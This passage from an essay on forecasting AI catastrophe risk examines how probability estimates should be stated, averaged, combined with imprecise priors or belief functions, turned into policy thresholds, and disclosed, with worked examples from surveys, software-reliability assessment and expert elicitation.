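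Stating estimates as numbers also makes it easier to find inconsistencies between them. A sceptic might put the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, give a 1% probability to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and say that such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are incoherent, because evidence that she considered 1% probable can multiply her estimate by at most 100, to one in 10,000. To make them consistent, she has to raise her current estimate of the risk, lower the probability she gives to the attack, or lower the estimate she would hold after it. If she had said only that the risk was "negligible" and that an attack would make her "more concerned", nobody could have detected the inconsistency.

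Another objection is that institutions already act on probabilities for things that can't be repeated. Repeated trials can't measure a particular company's chance of going bankrupt, yet investors' guesses about it help to set the share price, which lenders and managers take seriously. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we should act only on frequencies, but it is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't claim that. Investors can study thousands of other companies, many of which did fail, and those who guess badly lose money. They also risk mostly their own money or that of people who chose to invest, whereas a government imposes its policy on people who disagree.

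The tournament's near-zero correlations confirm that the claim about skill is right for now, but skill is a matter of degree. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones because someone who has predicted several correctly will probably do well on the next. No one yet has a similar record that extends to AI accidents, but a forecaster who predicted AI capabilities well, then AI accidents, then larger AI accidents would deserve some trust on catastrophe too.

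The political principle is the most disputable part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Declining to restrict AI also exposes people to a possible harm without their consent, and the case for declining depends on the risk being small or the restriction being useless. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, a forecast with no reference class, theory or track record behind it. A reader commenting under the essay asks how they can be confident of it. They could answer that whoever wants to limit freedom bears the burden of proof. This may be a sound rule for a liberal state, but a rule about who has to argue first is not evidence that the risk is low.

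They also make a more practical complaint, that forecasters turn vague fears into numbers which officials then turn back into vague feelings. This seems hard to answer. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%, roughly a thousand times higher than the essay would call optimistic. An official who accepted 15% and worked through the consequences would not have felt optimistic.

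### When the disagreement changes the decision

According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", and that level normally triggers mandatory precautions. Applied literally, such a rule would require precautions for 18 of the 24 risk domains in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. But a fixed threshold does not take into account how much the precautions cost.

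Under a cost-benefit rule, a policy that would remove the whole risk is worth adopting when the probability of catastrophe exceeds C/L, where C is the cost of the policy and L is the cost of the catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The threshold for a $50 billion policy is then 0.05%. The skeptics' opening median of 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% are both above it, so both groups should support the policy despite their 250-fold disagreement. For a $1 trillion policy, the threshold is 1%, so only the concerned group should support it.

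Assuming that a policy removes the whole risk is very generous. If the policy removes only a share r of the risk, the threshold becomes C/(r × L).

| Cost of policy | Share of risk removed | Threshold | At an estimate of 0.1% | At an estimate of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 100% | 0.05% | Adopt | Adopt |
| $50 billion | 10% | 0.5% | Reject | Adopt |
| $1 trillion | 100% | 1% | Reject | Adopt |
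| $1 trillion | 10% | 10% | Reject | Adopt |
| $1 trillion | 2% | 50% | Reject | Reject |

The two forecasters stop agreeing on the cheaper policy once it removes less than half of the risk. In the last row they agree again, this time to do nothing. If a policy makes catastrophe more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI development, then r is negative and no probability of catastrophe can justify the policy on these grounds. A disagreement that seems to be about p(doom) may therefore be about r, the share of the risk that a policy removes.

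Asking forecasters for r is harder than it sounds. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if some event occurs, from a causal one, which gives the event's effect on the outcome. Suppose there is a 20% chance that researchers discover something alarming about AI. Without restrictions, the risk of catastrophe would be 10% after such a discovery and 1% otherwise, and restrictions would halve the risk in either case. Governments have an 80% chance of imposing restrictions after an alarming discovery and a 10% chance otherwise. Accurate conditional forecasts would then put the risk at 3.5% if governments impose restrictions and 1.5% if they don't. Someone who read these as causal forecasts would conclude that restrictions more than double the risk, when they halve it.

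The loss is as disputable as the probability. If L includes everyone who might ever live, the threshold falls almost to zero, and nearly any estimate would justify nearly any policy that would help. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief worthwhile because the reward is infinite. They are right that the estimate then has no effect on the decision. A government that used a finite loss would still face thresholds too low for anyone to test forecasts well. Even if a forecaster found 6,000 independent events that she considered comparable, and none happened, this would be only moderate evidence that their chances were below 0.05%.

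A threshold can also magnify flaws in the method used to collect an estimate. In the public survey, for example, the median probability of extinction caused by AI was 2% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds, according to the passage that titotal quotes. The first answer is above both the 0.05% and the 1% thresholds and the second is far below both, so if a government followed public opinion, its policy would depend on the format of the question.

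In other cases a large disagreement does not affect the decision. The expert panel's estimates of 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress both exceed a threshold of 1%, so a government that trusted them could act without first determining how fast AI will advance. If the threshold were 5%, only the rapid-progress estimate would exceed it, and the government would have to determine which rate of progress to expect.

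Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The benefits of such policies exceed their costs even without counting the avoided catastrophe, so their threshold is zero. They are a sensible place to start, and people with very different estimates are most likely to agree on them. But the reader who questioned Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence also asked whether these policies would be enough if the risk is high. A policy that is justified at a 0.1% risk because it costs little may leave most of the danger in place, and if the risk is 25%, choosing it over a stronger policy could be an enormous mistake.

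## Ranges, sets of priors and belief functions

Forecasters who distrust a single number, such as 10%, can give a range instead, such as 0.1% to 20%. The meaning of the range depends on how they arrived at its endpoints, even if it sounds more candid than a single number.

The two ends of a range sometimes come from two groups of people. The skeptics and the concerned participants ended their debate with medians of 0.12% and 20%, so a range between those figures describes their disagreement. A range can also describe one person's uncertainty about a probability. An engineer may think that a safeguard fails on 0.1% of attempts if its design is sound and on 20% if it has a flaw, and an inspection could show which is the case. Or a range can measure how unstable one person's judgement is. A forecaster may answer 0.1% on Monday and 20% on Friday without having learned anything in between. Asking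 her on ten more days would give a steadier average, but no new information about AI.

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who will bet on an event at odds that imply a probability of 1% and against it at odds that imply 10%, but will take neither side at odds in between. This person has a buying price and a selling price but no single credence. The post argues that anyone who needs one number from the range from 1% to 10% should average the two probabilities, which gives 5.5%. The main rival method, taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives 3.2%.

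### Which average to use

Suppose a forecaster gives equal credence to two theories. On one, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, and on the other it is 20%. Her probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean, 10.05%. The geometric mean, the square root of 0.001 × 0.2, is only 1.4%.

For a single decision she should use 10.05%. If a coin toss decides whether she draws from an urn with one red ball in 1,000 or an urn with 200 in 1,000, she will draw a red ball 10.05% of the time, and anyone who priced bets on red at the geometric mean, 1.4%, would lose money. The geometric mean is also incoherent, because applying it to the two probabilities of no catastrophe, 99.9% and 80%, gives 89.4%, and the two results add up to only 90.8%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds fixes the addition, with 1.6% for catastrophe and 98.4% against, but 1.6% is still too low a price for a bet on red.

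Geometric means of odds are easier to justify when 0.1% and 20% are two people's considered forecasts of the same event. Suppose both people learn of a finding with a likelihood ratio of 10. An analyst can average their forecasts before or after updating on it. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 13.7% in either order. Taking the arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 52.8% if the analyst averages first and 36.2% if the analyst updates first, although the evidence is the same. Averaging odds has also scored better in some tests on resolved forecasting questions, though few of those questions concerned anything like extinction.

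The forecaster with two theories doesn't have this problem. The finding was more probable under the theory that puts the risk at 20%, so she also raises her credence in that theory. She then reaches 52.8% in either order.

### The 1.6% estimate

The choice of average explains the main result of Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest. The essay estimates the risk that an AGI, if built, escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. It uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which six things must all happen, from strong incentives to build such systems to the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

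Bates surveyed 42 people from communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Multiplying their average answers for the six steps gives 18.7%. Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six, and repeat this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the results, calculated from odds, was about 1.6%.

Bates attributes the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% to uncertainty that earlier estimates had ignored. But when the draws are independent, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the arithmetic means, however uncertain each step is. The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 results was about 9.7%. The 18.7% is higher because the survey's "averages" are apparently also geometric means of odds, which exceed the arithmetic mean when answers are high. For answers of 50% and 99%, the arithmetic mean is 74.5%, while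 the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, is 91%. The same survey thus gives 18.7%, 9.7% or 1.6%, depending on how and when the analyst takes the average.

Bates's figures also rule out 1.6% as a betting probability. The risk was 50% or more in about 5% of the simulations, and those simulations alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe.

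The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens when some estimates imply many civilisations. Bates quotes Scott Alexander's illustration, in which God tosses a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but it would be no surprise to find none. This works because the average is a number of civilisations rather than a probability of seeing one, whereas an average of probabilities of catastrophe, weighted by credence, is itself a probability of catastrophe.

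Bates also changed answers of 0% to 1% to work with odds. Without a change like this, a single zero would have made the whole estimate zero.

Bates lists other weaknesses. The most serious is that the simulation treats the six steps as independent. As in the cyberattack models, this makes the estimate too low if one underlying fact, such as how hard AI systems are to control, raises or lowers the probabilities of several steps together. The essay also relies on one model with a single route to catastrophe, and Bates accepts that the result describes what the surveyed people believe.

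Bates argues more convincingly that the spread of estimates matters. In about half of the simulations the risk was below 3%, and a funder might want different strategies for a dangerous world and a fairly safe one. The forecaster who is torn between 0.1% and 20% might be considering a $1 trillion policy that would remove a tenth of the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe. At 10.05%, the average of her two estimates, the policy has an expected net benefit of $5 billion, so it is barely worth adopting. If she could first find out which theory is right, she would adopt it only in the 20% case, for an expected net benefit of $500 billion. Research that settled the question would therefore be worth up to $495 billion to her, but nothing to someone who was sure that the chance was exactly 10.05%.

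### Keeping several priors

To take an average, the forecaster has to decide how much credence to give each theory. If she has no basis for those weights, she can instead keep a set of priors and update each one. Robust Bayesian analysis does this and reports the lowest and highest posteriors that the set allows. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that the gap between these two posteriors measures how robust the conclusion is. If the gap is small enough, not knowing the right prior does little harm.

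One common set of priors mixes the original prior with a small share, ε, of any other prior. The forecaster who moved from 2% to 5% on a test result with a likelihood ratio of 2.6 might have 10% doubt about her prior, so that ε is 10%. Her prior probability then ranges from 0.9 × 2% = 1.8% to 1.8% + 10% = 11.8%, and the same test result gives posteriors from 4.5% to 26%. With only 1% doubt, the posteriors range from 5.0% to 7.4%. The upper end moves so much because the other prior could assign catastrophe a probability of 100%.

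For rates, the statistician Peter Walley proposed the imprecise beta model. It contains every beta prior with the same weight, s imaginary trials, whatever its mean. After k events in n trials, the posterior mean lies between

k / (n + s) and (k + s) / (n + s)

Walley recommended a weight, s, of 1 or 2. Before any data arrive, the range is 0 to 100%, which represents ignorance more faithfully than a uniform prior does. With s = 2 and no events in 100 trials, the range narrows to between 0 and 2.0%. The uniform prior belongs to this set of priors, and its estimate of 1.0% is in the middle of the range. Three events in 200 trials would give a range of 1.5% to 2.5%.

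The upper end is useful because it shows how much risk is still possible after a clean record. The lower end stays at zero until something goes wrong, because the set includes priors with means arbitrarily close to zero. The upper end also depends on s. If s is 1, for example, it is 1.0% after 100 clean trials. For catastrophe, the model's range reflects how little evidence there is, but it is too wide to be helpful. If the four years in the earlier example count as four safe trials, the risk next year is between 0 and 33%. Counting deployments instead of years raises the upper end only to about 36%.

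A forecaster who includes every possible prior, however cautious that seems, cannot learn from evidence. Suppose strong evidence divides the odds of catastrophe by 1,000. A prior of 99.9999% would still give a posterior of 99.9%, and every other posterior can be reached from some prior, so the range is 0 to 100% both before and after the evidence. The imprecise beta model avoids this problem by limiting every prior to the weight of s trials, so that enough data can overwhelm all of them. A single event such as extinction offers no series of trials, so the forecaster has to exclude some priors by judgement if she wants to learn anything.

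### Evidence that widens the range

A range can also widen when evidence arrives. The gap between the forecasters who started at 0.1% and 25% widened after moderately alarming evidence, though reassuring evidence would have narrowed it. In a stranger effect called dilation, the range widens whatever the evidence turns out to be.

Suppose a regulator tosses a fair coin without looking at it, so her probability of heads is exactly 50%. She also puts the probability that an AI model has a hidden flaw at between 10% and 90%, independent of the coin. A colleague who knows how the coin landed and whether the model is flawed then tells her whether the two "match", meaning either heads and a flawed model or tails and a sound one. If he reports a match, the coin shows heads exactly when the model is flawed, so her probability of heads now ranges from 10% to 90%. If he reports no match, the coin shows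 heads exactly when the model is sound, which gives the same range.

Critics find this absurd, because she knows in advance that either answer will leave her less definite about the coin. Under some decision rules, she would pay her colleague to keep quiet. A forecaster with a single prior never has reason to refuse free evidence, as long as she can ignore what doesn't help.

Defenders of sets reply that the colleague should be less definite, because she has linked a coin she understands to a model she doesn't. Each prior in the set also updates consistently. If a prior gives a flaw probability x, the probability of heads becomes x after a match and 1 − x otherwise, and the two average to 50%. The reply seems to describe what she knows correctly, but she still has to decide what to do with such a wide range.

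### Deciding with a set

Consider a policy that costs $1 trillion and removes the whole risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe. If the set of estimates runs from 0.1% to 25%, the expected loss without the policy is anywhere from $0.1 trillion to $25 trillion. Three rules for choosing give three different answers:

- Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin) chooses the option with the best worst-case expectation. It favours the policy, since a loss of $1 trillion is better than one of $25 trillion.
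- A unanimity rule prefers one option only if every prior in the set does. Here it gives no verdict.
- A permissive rule allows any option that is best on at least one prior, so the government may adopt the policy or reject it.

Γ-maximin is the most decisive of these, but it considers only the most pessimistic prior. It would also favour a $20 trillion policy, even though that policy costs more than it saves on every estimate below 20%. Adding one forecaster with an estimate of 90% would raise the maximum acceptable price to $90 trillion.

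An example by the philosopher Adam Elga shows another difficulty. Suppose someone's range for an event is 30% to 70%. One bet wins her $15 if the event happens and costs her $10 if it doesn't. A second bet costs her $10 if the event happens and wins her $15 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But each bet has an expected loss of $2.50 at one end of her range, so if she considers them separately, she must refuse both under Γ-maximin and may refuse both under the permissive rule. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one. Defenders of sets can answer that she should evaluate the bets as a package, but this helps only if she knows that the second offer is coming.

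### Worst cases in software safety

Engineers who assess safety-critical software use a practical version of Γ-maximin called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor needs to supply only the statements she can defend, rather than a full prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of being "80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than" one in 1,000. The method then finds the least favourable posterior that any prior compatible with those statements could produce.

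Suppose she is θ confident that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most some larger value p. After n trials without failure, the lowest confidence compatible with her statement is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose an assessor has prior probability θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most p. The worst prior puts θ exactly at ε, the value in that range that makes a clean record least likely. It puts the rest just above p, where the claim is false but a clean record is still fairly likely. Under this prior, an assessor who starts 80% confident that the rate is below 0.1% needs 173 clean trials to be 95% confident that it is below 1%. No number of clean trials can guarantee her more than 80% confidence that it is below 0.1%. Her guaranteed confidence that it is below 0.05% stays at zero, because all of the 80%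 could lie between 0.05% and 0.1%.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, apply this formula to driverless cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the classical method, a car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least that safe. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, the conservative method requires only 69 million. If she is 10% confident of that, it requires 476 million. The conservative method therefore still depends on the assessor's opinion, since raising her initial confidence from 10% to 90% reduces the required testing by about 400 million miles.

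Using only the probabilities that a prior assigns to a few intervals is still much more cautious than trusting every detail of the prior. Salako and Muhammad consider software that must have about a 99% probability of handling its next 46 tasks without failure. With a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free tests are enough. They then keep only the probabilities which that prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The requirement rises to 46,861 tests. The tenfold difference comes entirely from assumptions few assessors could justify about how the probability is spread within each range.

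A single failure can make the target unreachable. If the middle interval extended up to 0.1%, one failure would rule out the most favourable case, a rate of zero, and the worst-case prior would put all the middle interval's probability at its upper end, 0.1%. However many successes followed, the guaranteed probability of 46 more could not exceed 0.999^46, or 95.5%. With only two intervals, it would stay at zero. Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this is too conservative. In their view, it shows which unfavourable claims the assessor's limited beliefs can't rule out.

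They also point out that no prior is conservative for every purpose. The worst-case prior changes with the data and the claim, and it doesn't represent what the assessor believes. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, and they cite earlier work in which small departures from independence made a large difference.

To apply the same approach to catastrophe, suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that the annual risk is at most 0.1%, and has no view about the remaining 10%. Her worst-case estimate starts at 10.1%, since the remainder could be a certainty of catastrophe. After four safe years it falls to about 1.0%, because those years rule out certain catastrophe. If she had been only 50% confident, her worst-case estimate after the same four years would be about 6.1%. These results are more informative than the imprecise beta model's range of 0 to 33%, but only because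 she made one strong statement at the start. Like the earlier calculations from safe years, this one treats the years as exchangeable.

### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

Every method so far describes uncertainty with one probability or a set of them. Lohn instead proposes belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. For example, if a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard, a juror has 80% belief in Mustard's guilt. The other 20% represents ignorance rather than evidence of innocence, since an unreliable witness may accuse the right man by luck.

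For AI, Lohn would ask each expert for a triplet [C, N, I] that adds up to 1. C is the strength of the evidence that a catastrophe will happen, N is the strength of the evidence that it won't, and I is ignorance. Belief in catastrophe is C, and its plausibility is C + I, which equals 1 − N. Lohn's die, with three of its six faces visible (one star and two blanks), has the triplet [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

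Triplets can distinguish opinions that look the same when expressed as a single number. Lohn converts a triplet to a probability using C/(C + N), so an expert who says 25% could be claiming full knowledge, [0.25, 0.75, 0], or almost none, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The skeptics and the concerned participants could even have equal belief in catastrophe, despite the 250-fold gap between their probabilities. A skeptic at [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] has a probability of 0.1%, while a concerned participant at [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] has a probability of 25%. They would disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much they don't know. This is only a possibility, since nobody asked the participants for triplets, but it would be worth finding out.

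### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert gives [0.15, 0.85, 0] and another gives [0.20, 0.80, 0]. To combine them, an analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. No ignorance remains, so plausibility is also 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. The results also depend on how the analyst interprets the experts' 15% and 20%.

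| Interpretation of the two experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The remainder is evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The remainder is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| The remainder is evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The remainder is evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

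Dempster's rule combines the experts' estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either. Bayes's theorem gives the same answer if both experts started at 50% and independent evidence lowered their estimates, because each then adds a reason to doubt catastrophe. If both had started at 1%, their evidence would have raised their estimates, and combining it would give 81%. Applying Dempster's rule to these triplets therefore means implicitly assuming a prior of 50%.

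Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. Ten experts at [0.15, 0, 0.85] would produce a combined belief of 80%, even if all ten had read the same article. For experts who share evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which is related to the geometric mean. It turns the two triplets with 30% reliability into about [0.05, 0.25, 0.70].

An example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh shows another danger. In a version adapted to AI, one investigator is 99% sure that an accident caused an incident, and another is 99% sure it was misuse. Each assigns the remaining 1% to sabotage and zero to the other's explanation. Dempster's rule then makes sabotage certain, because it is the only explanation that neither investigator ruled out. Bayes's theorem gives the same result with those inputs, so much of the problem comes from the zero probabilities. Yager's rule returns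 almost complete ignorance, which seems more reasonable.

### Turning belief back into a decision

Lohn's conversion formula leaves ignorance out of the calculation. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] it gives 0.001/0.004, or 25%, which amounts to dividing the unknown 99.6% in the same proportion as the known 0.4%. Splitting the ignorance evenly gives 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. Lohn's footnote describes ignorance as "effectively a uniform prior (i.e., 0.5)", which would suggest the even split rather than the formula. The formula is also very unstable when ignorance is high. Moving 0.001 from ignorance to evidence for catastrophe raises the result from 25% to 40%, and for complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1], the formula divides zero by zero.

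Plausibility doesn't solve the problem, because it is high for anything we know little about. Someone who knew nothing about AI, asteroids or a new virus would assign a plausibility of 1 to harm from each. Lohn acknowledges that ignorance about AI may produce alarmingly large plausibilities that motivate more aggressive policies. Adopting those policies would be a mistake if the plausibilities came only from ignorance, since an official could get the same numbers for the harm a policy might cause.

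The computer scientist Judea Pearl has long made a similar criticism. He argued that belief functions measure how far the evidence proves a claim, not how likely the claim is to be true, and that the resulting beliefs are a poor basis for decisions. Lohn calls him a frequent critic and quotes his remark that belief and plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". Pearl was praising them as a way of describing evidence, and was much less impressed by the rules for combining it.

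Lohn acknowledges most of the limits. No combination rule is always right, and some produce paradoxes. Experts who supply triplets are still trying "to quantify the unknowable", and they may be less accurate with triplets than with probabilities, which they have had more practice giving. Lohn mainly wants to make communication clearer, and he accepts that probability may turn out to be the best tool. His most useful suggestion, which needs none of the arithmetic, is that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that it won't.

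## What forecasters should disclose

If a forecaster publishes only "5%", readers cannot tell what the number describes, how much of it is opinion, or what they should conclude if they started from a different prior. Disclosing about ten items would fix this, and each would prevent a particular mistake.

Forecasters should state the event, its deadline and the policies they assume. "AI catastrophe" is too vague, since the gap between the skeptics' estimates and those of the concerned participants shrank from 250-fold to 32-fold when the definition changed. Policy assumptions also affect the estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 5% under present rules and sees a 60% chance that governments will adopt rules that halve it. Her overall estimate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 2.5%, or 3.5%. A government that mistook the 3.5% for the risk under present rules would underestimate how much it could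 reduce the risk by acting.

Forecasters should also disclose their prior and its source, which even statisticians often leave out. Kruschke (2021), in *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines*, cites a review of 99 applied Bayesian articles, 55.6% of which did not report the numbers that define the prior. He asks analysts to state the prior, justify it, and check it by simulating data from it. A uniform prior on the annual probability of catastrophe fails this check badly, because 80% of the four-year histories it generates contain at least one catastrophe, compared with about 4% under a Beta(1, 99) prior.

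A forecaster should also list the evidence she used and say whether she already knew it when she chose the prior. If she settled on a prior of 2% after reading about an alarming test, raising it to 5% because of that test counts the test twice. Without the test, her prior would have been about 0.8%.

Forecasters tell readers more about their evidence by disclosing both likelihoods than by disclosing only the ratio. The 52% and 20% in the earlier example have a ratio of 2.6, and so do 2.6% and 1%. But if the test had found nothing, the forecaster's 2% prior should have fallen to 1.2% with the larger pair and hardly at all with the smaller one. Readers who see only the ratio can't tell whether a negative result would have lowered the estimate much.

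Forecasters should name the reference classes they considered and rejected, and give the prior each would have produced. Freitas-Groff's extinction prior was 6.25% when the comparison was with great apes and 0.11% when it was with all primates. A forecaster who tried both and published only one would hide how much the prior depended on that choice.

A forecaster also needs to say which pieces of evidence depend on one another. Two independent tests with likelihood ratios of 2.6 would raise a 2% prior to 12%, but if the second test only repeats the first, the prior should rise only to 5%. A group also has to state its pooling rule, since Bates's survey produced 18.7%, 9.7% or 1.6% depending on which kind of average is used. It should ideally publish the members' first answers along with the final ones. In climate science, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*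 (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) advises members of a team to write down their own assessments before any discussion, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it.

Comparing results under different priors shows how much an estimate depends on the forecaster's own opinion. In the review of 99 articles, 87.9% did not include this analysis.

Forecasters who list the findings that would change their estimate will find it harder to explain those findings away later. *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, already requires US intelligence analysts to identify indicators that would alter their judgements. They must also say whether a judgement has changed since the last published analysis, and what new information or reasoning led to the change.

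Finally, forecasters should disclose their interests. Someone who sells AI systems may gain from a low estimate, and someone who raises money for safety research may gain from a high one. An interest doesn't make an estimate wrong, but readers should know about it because nobody can check a subjective prior against records, so they have to decide how far to trust the person who chose it.

### A model disclosure for a 5% estimate

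The following disclosure is for the forecaster who moved from 2% to 5% after a safety test. The details are invented.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Event and deadline | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 |
| Policy assumption | Laws and company safeguards stay roughly as they are now |
| Estimate | 5% |
| Prior and source | 2%, set by judgement and written down a month before the test |
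| Reference class | Earlier technologies that specialists thought could kill on this scale. Rejected: all major inventions (prior about 0.2%) and the arrival of new intelligent species (about 10%) |
| Evidence | One test, which found that a new model had a dangerous capability. The result was unknown when the forecaster chose the prior |
| Likelihoods | 52% if catastrophe is coming, 20% if it is not; both are judgements |
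| Dependence | Two other teams reported the same capability in the same model. These reports count as one finding |
| Pooling | None, since there is one forecaster |
| Other priors | 0.2% gives 0.5%; 10% gives 22% |
| Other likelihoods | If the 20% were 40%, the estimate would be 2.6%; if it were 10%, 9.6% |
| What would change it | If the result proves to be a testing error, the estimate returns to 2% |
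| Interests | The forecaster works for a company that sells safety tests |

The row for other priors matters most to readers who disagree with the forecaster. Moving the prior from 0.2% to 10% changes the estimate by a factor of 43, while changing the doubtful likelihood from 40% to 10% changes it by a factor of less than four. The estimate therefore still depends mostly on the prior, which readers could not have learned from the 5% alone.

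### What a reader with another prior can reuse

A reader with a different prior can use the likelihoods and ignore the 5%. For small priors, multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 2.6 is close enough, so 0.2% becomes about 0.5%. For larger priors the result is too high. Multiplying a 10% prior gives 26%, but the correct figure is 22%.

A reader can apply a forecaster's likelihood ratio to her own prior if three conditions hold. First, she must accept the two likelihoods or replace them. Second, her prior must not already reflect the test, as it might if she has read about it in the news. Third, she must be asking about the same event as the forecaster, because a dangerous hacking capability may be strong evidence that a large cyberattack is coming but weak evidence about extinction.

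The likelihood ratio has to be combined with a prior to give a probability of catastrophe. Kruschke points out that basing a decision on the ratio alone amounts to assuming a prior of 50%, which in this case would give a 72% probability of catastrophe. He quotes a comment on research into extrasensory perception, where sensible odds against the effect may be millions to one. A result that favours the effect by 330 to 1 would then raise its probability only to about 0.03%.

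Kruschke therefore recommends reporting the smallest prior that would take the posterior past a decision threshold. For the thresholds in the earlier policy examples, which assumed a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, the test gives these values:

| Policy | Threshold | Smallest prior that reaches it after the test |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion, removes the whole risk | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| $1 trillion, removes the whole risk | 1% | 0.4% |
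| $1 trillion, removes a tenth of the risk | 10% | 4.1% |

An official whose prior is 1% can see from the table that she should support the second policy and reject the third, even if she thinks the forecaster's 2% is baseless. The forecaster would make the same decisions.

### When the prior came from data

A prior estimated from data needs different disclosures, because readers can dispute the facts behind it as well as the analyst's opinions. For example, the earlier Beta(0.96, 47) prior for AI systems' failure rates turned two failures in 50 trials into an estimate of 3.0%. Readers need to know which systems the analyst used, how many there were and how many trials each had. Five systems might produce the same two parameters as 500, but they would provide very little evidence about the spread of true rates.

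How cases were selected for the dataset can matter more than how many there are. Suppose half of all systems fail on 1% of attempts and half on 3%, and developers publish a 50-attempt test only if it has no failures. They will publish about 61% of the tests on the more reliable systems and 22% of the tests on the others. The systems in the public record will then have an average failure rate of about 1.5%, compared with 2% for all systems. An analyst who fits a prior to the published results will be even further off, because those results contain no failures and the best-fitting prior puts the rate at zero. Finding the unpublished tests would help correct this error, which would persist however many more tests were published under the same rule.

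The analyst should disclose how she fitted the prior, because different methods treat uncertainty differently. She should say whether she left the new case out of the fit, and whether she treated the fitted prior as exact or put a second prior on its parameters. If she used a second prior, she should disclose it as she would any other subjective prior.

Finally, a forecaster who fits a prior to earlier systems has to explain why the new system is comparable to them. The fact that they are all language models is a poor reason if the new one's developers trained it in a new way or gave it tools that the others lacked. Listing these differences doesn't settle whether the systems are comparable, but it lets readers refit the prior to a narrower group of systems, which they can't do with a prior based only on a forecaster's judgment.

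### What existing standards require

Several existing standards cover parts of this list. Kruschke's guidelines are the closest match on priors. Their six steps cover the model, the computation, the posterior, any decision, the sensitivity analysis and the materials others need to reproduce the work. They require analysts to show whether a decision would change under a different prior. But Kruschke wrote them for analyses of datasets, and much of their content concerns software that a forecaster with one prior and one likelihood ratio does not need.

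Elicitation protocols are better at recording where judgements came from. SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is one of the best known. Its standard forms record who took part, their expertise and interests, the evidence they had and the exact definition of the quantity. Each expert first gives a private judgement. The group then discusses the differences and tries to agree on the distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing everyone. The IDEA protocol, which SaferAI used for its cyberattack models, instead averages the experts' revised answers, so calling its result an "expert consensus" would be misleading.

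The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which a single probability does not separate. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, while confidence is a verbal rating, from "very low" to "very high", of how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues also require a "traceable account", a description in the text of the evidence, agreement and reasoning behind each key finding. Lohn wants something similar from AI forecasters when he asks about the strength of the evidence on each side.

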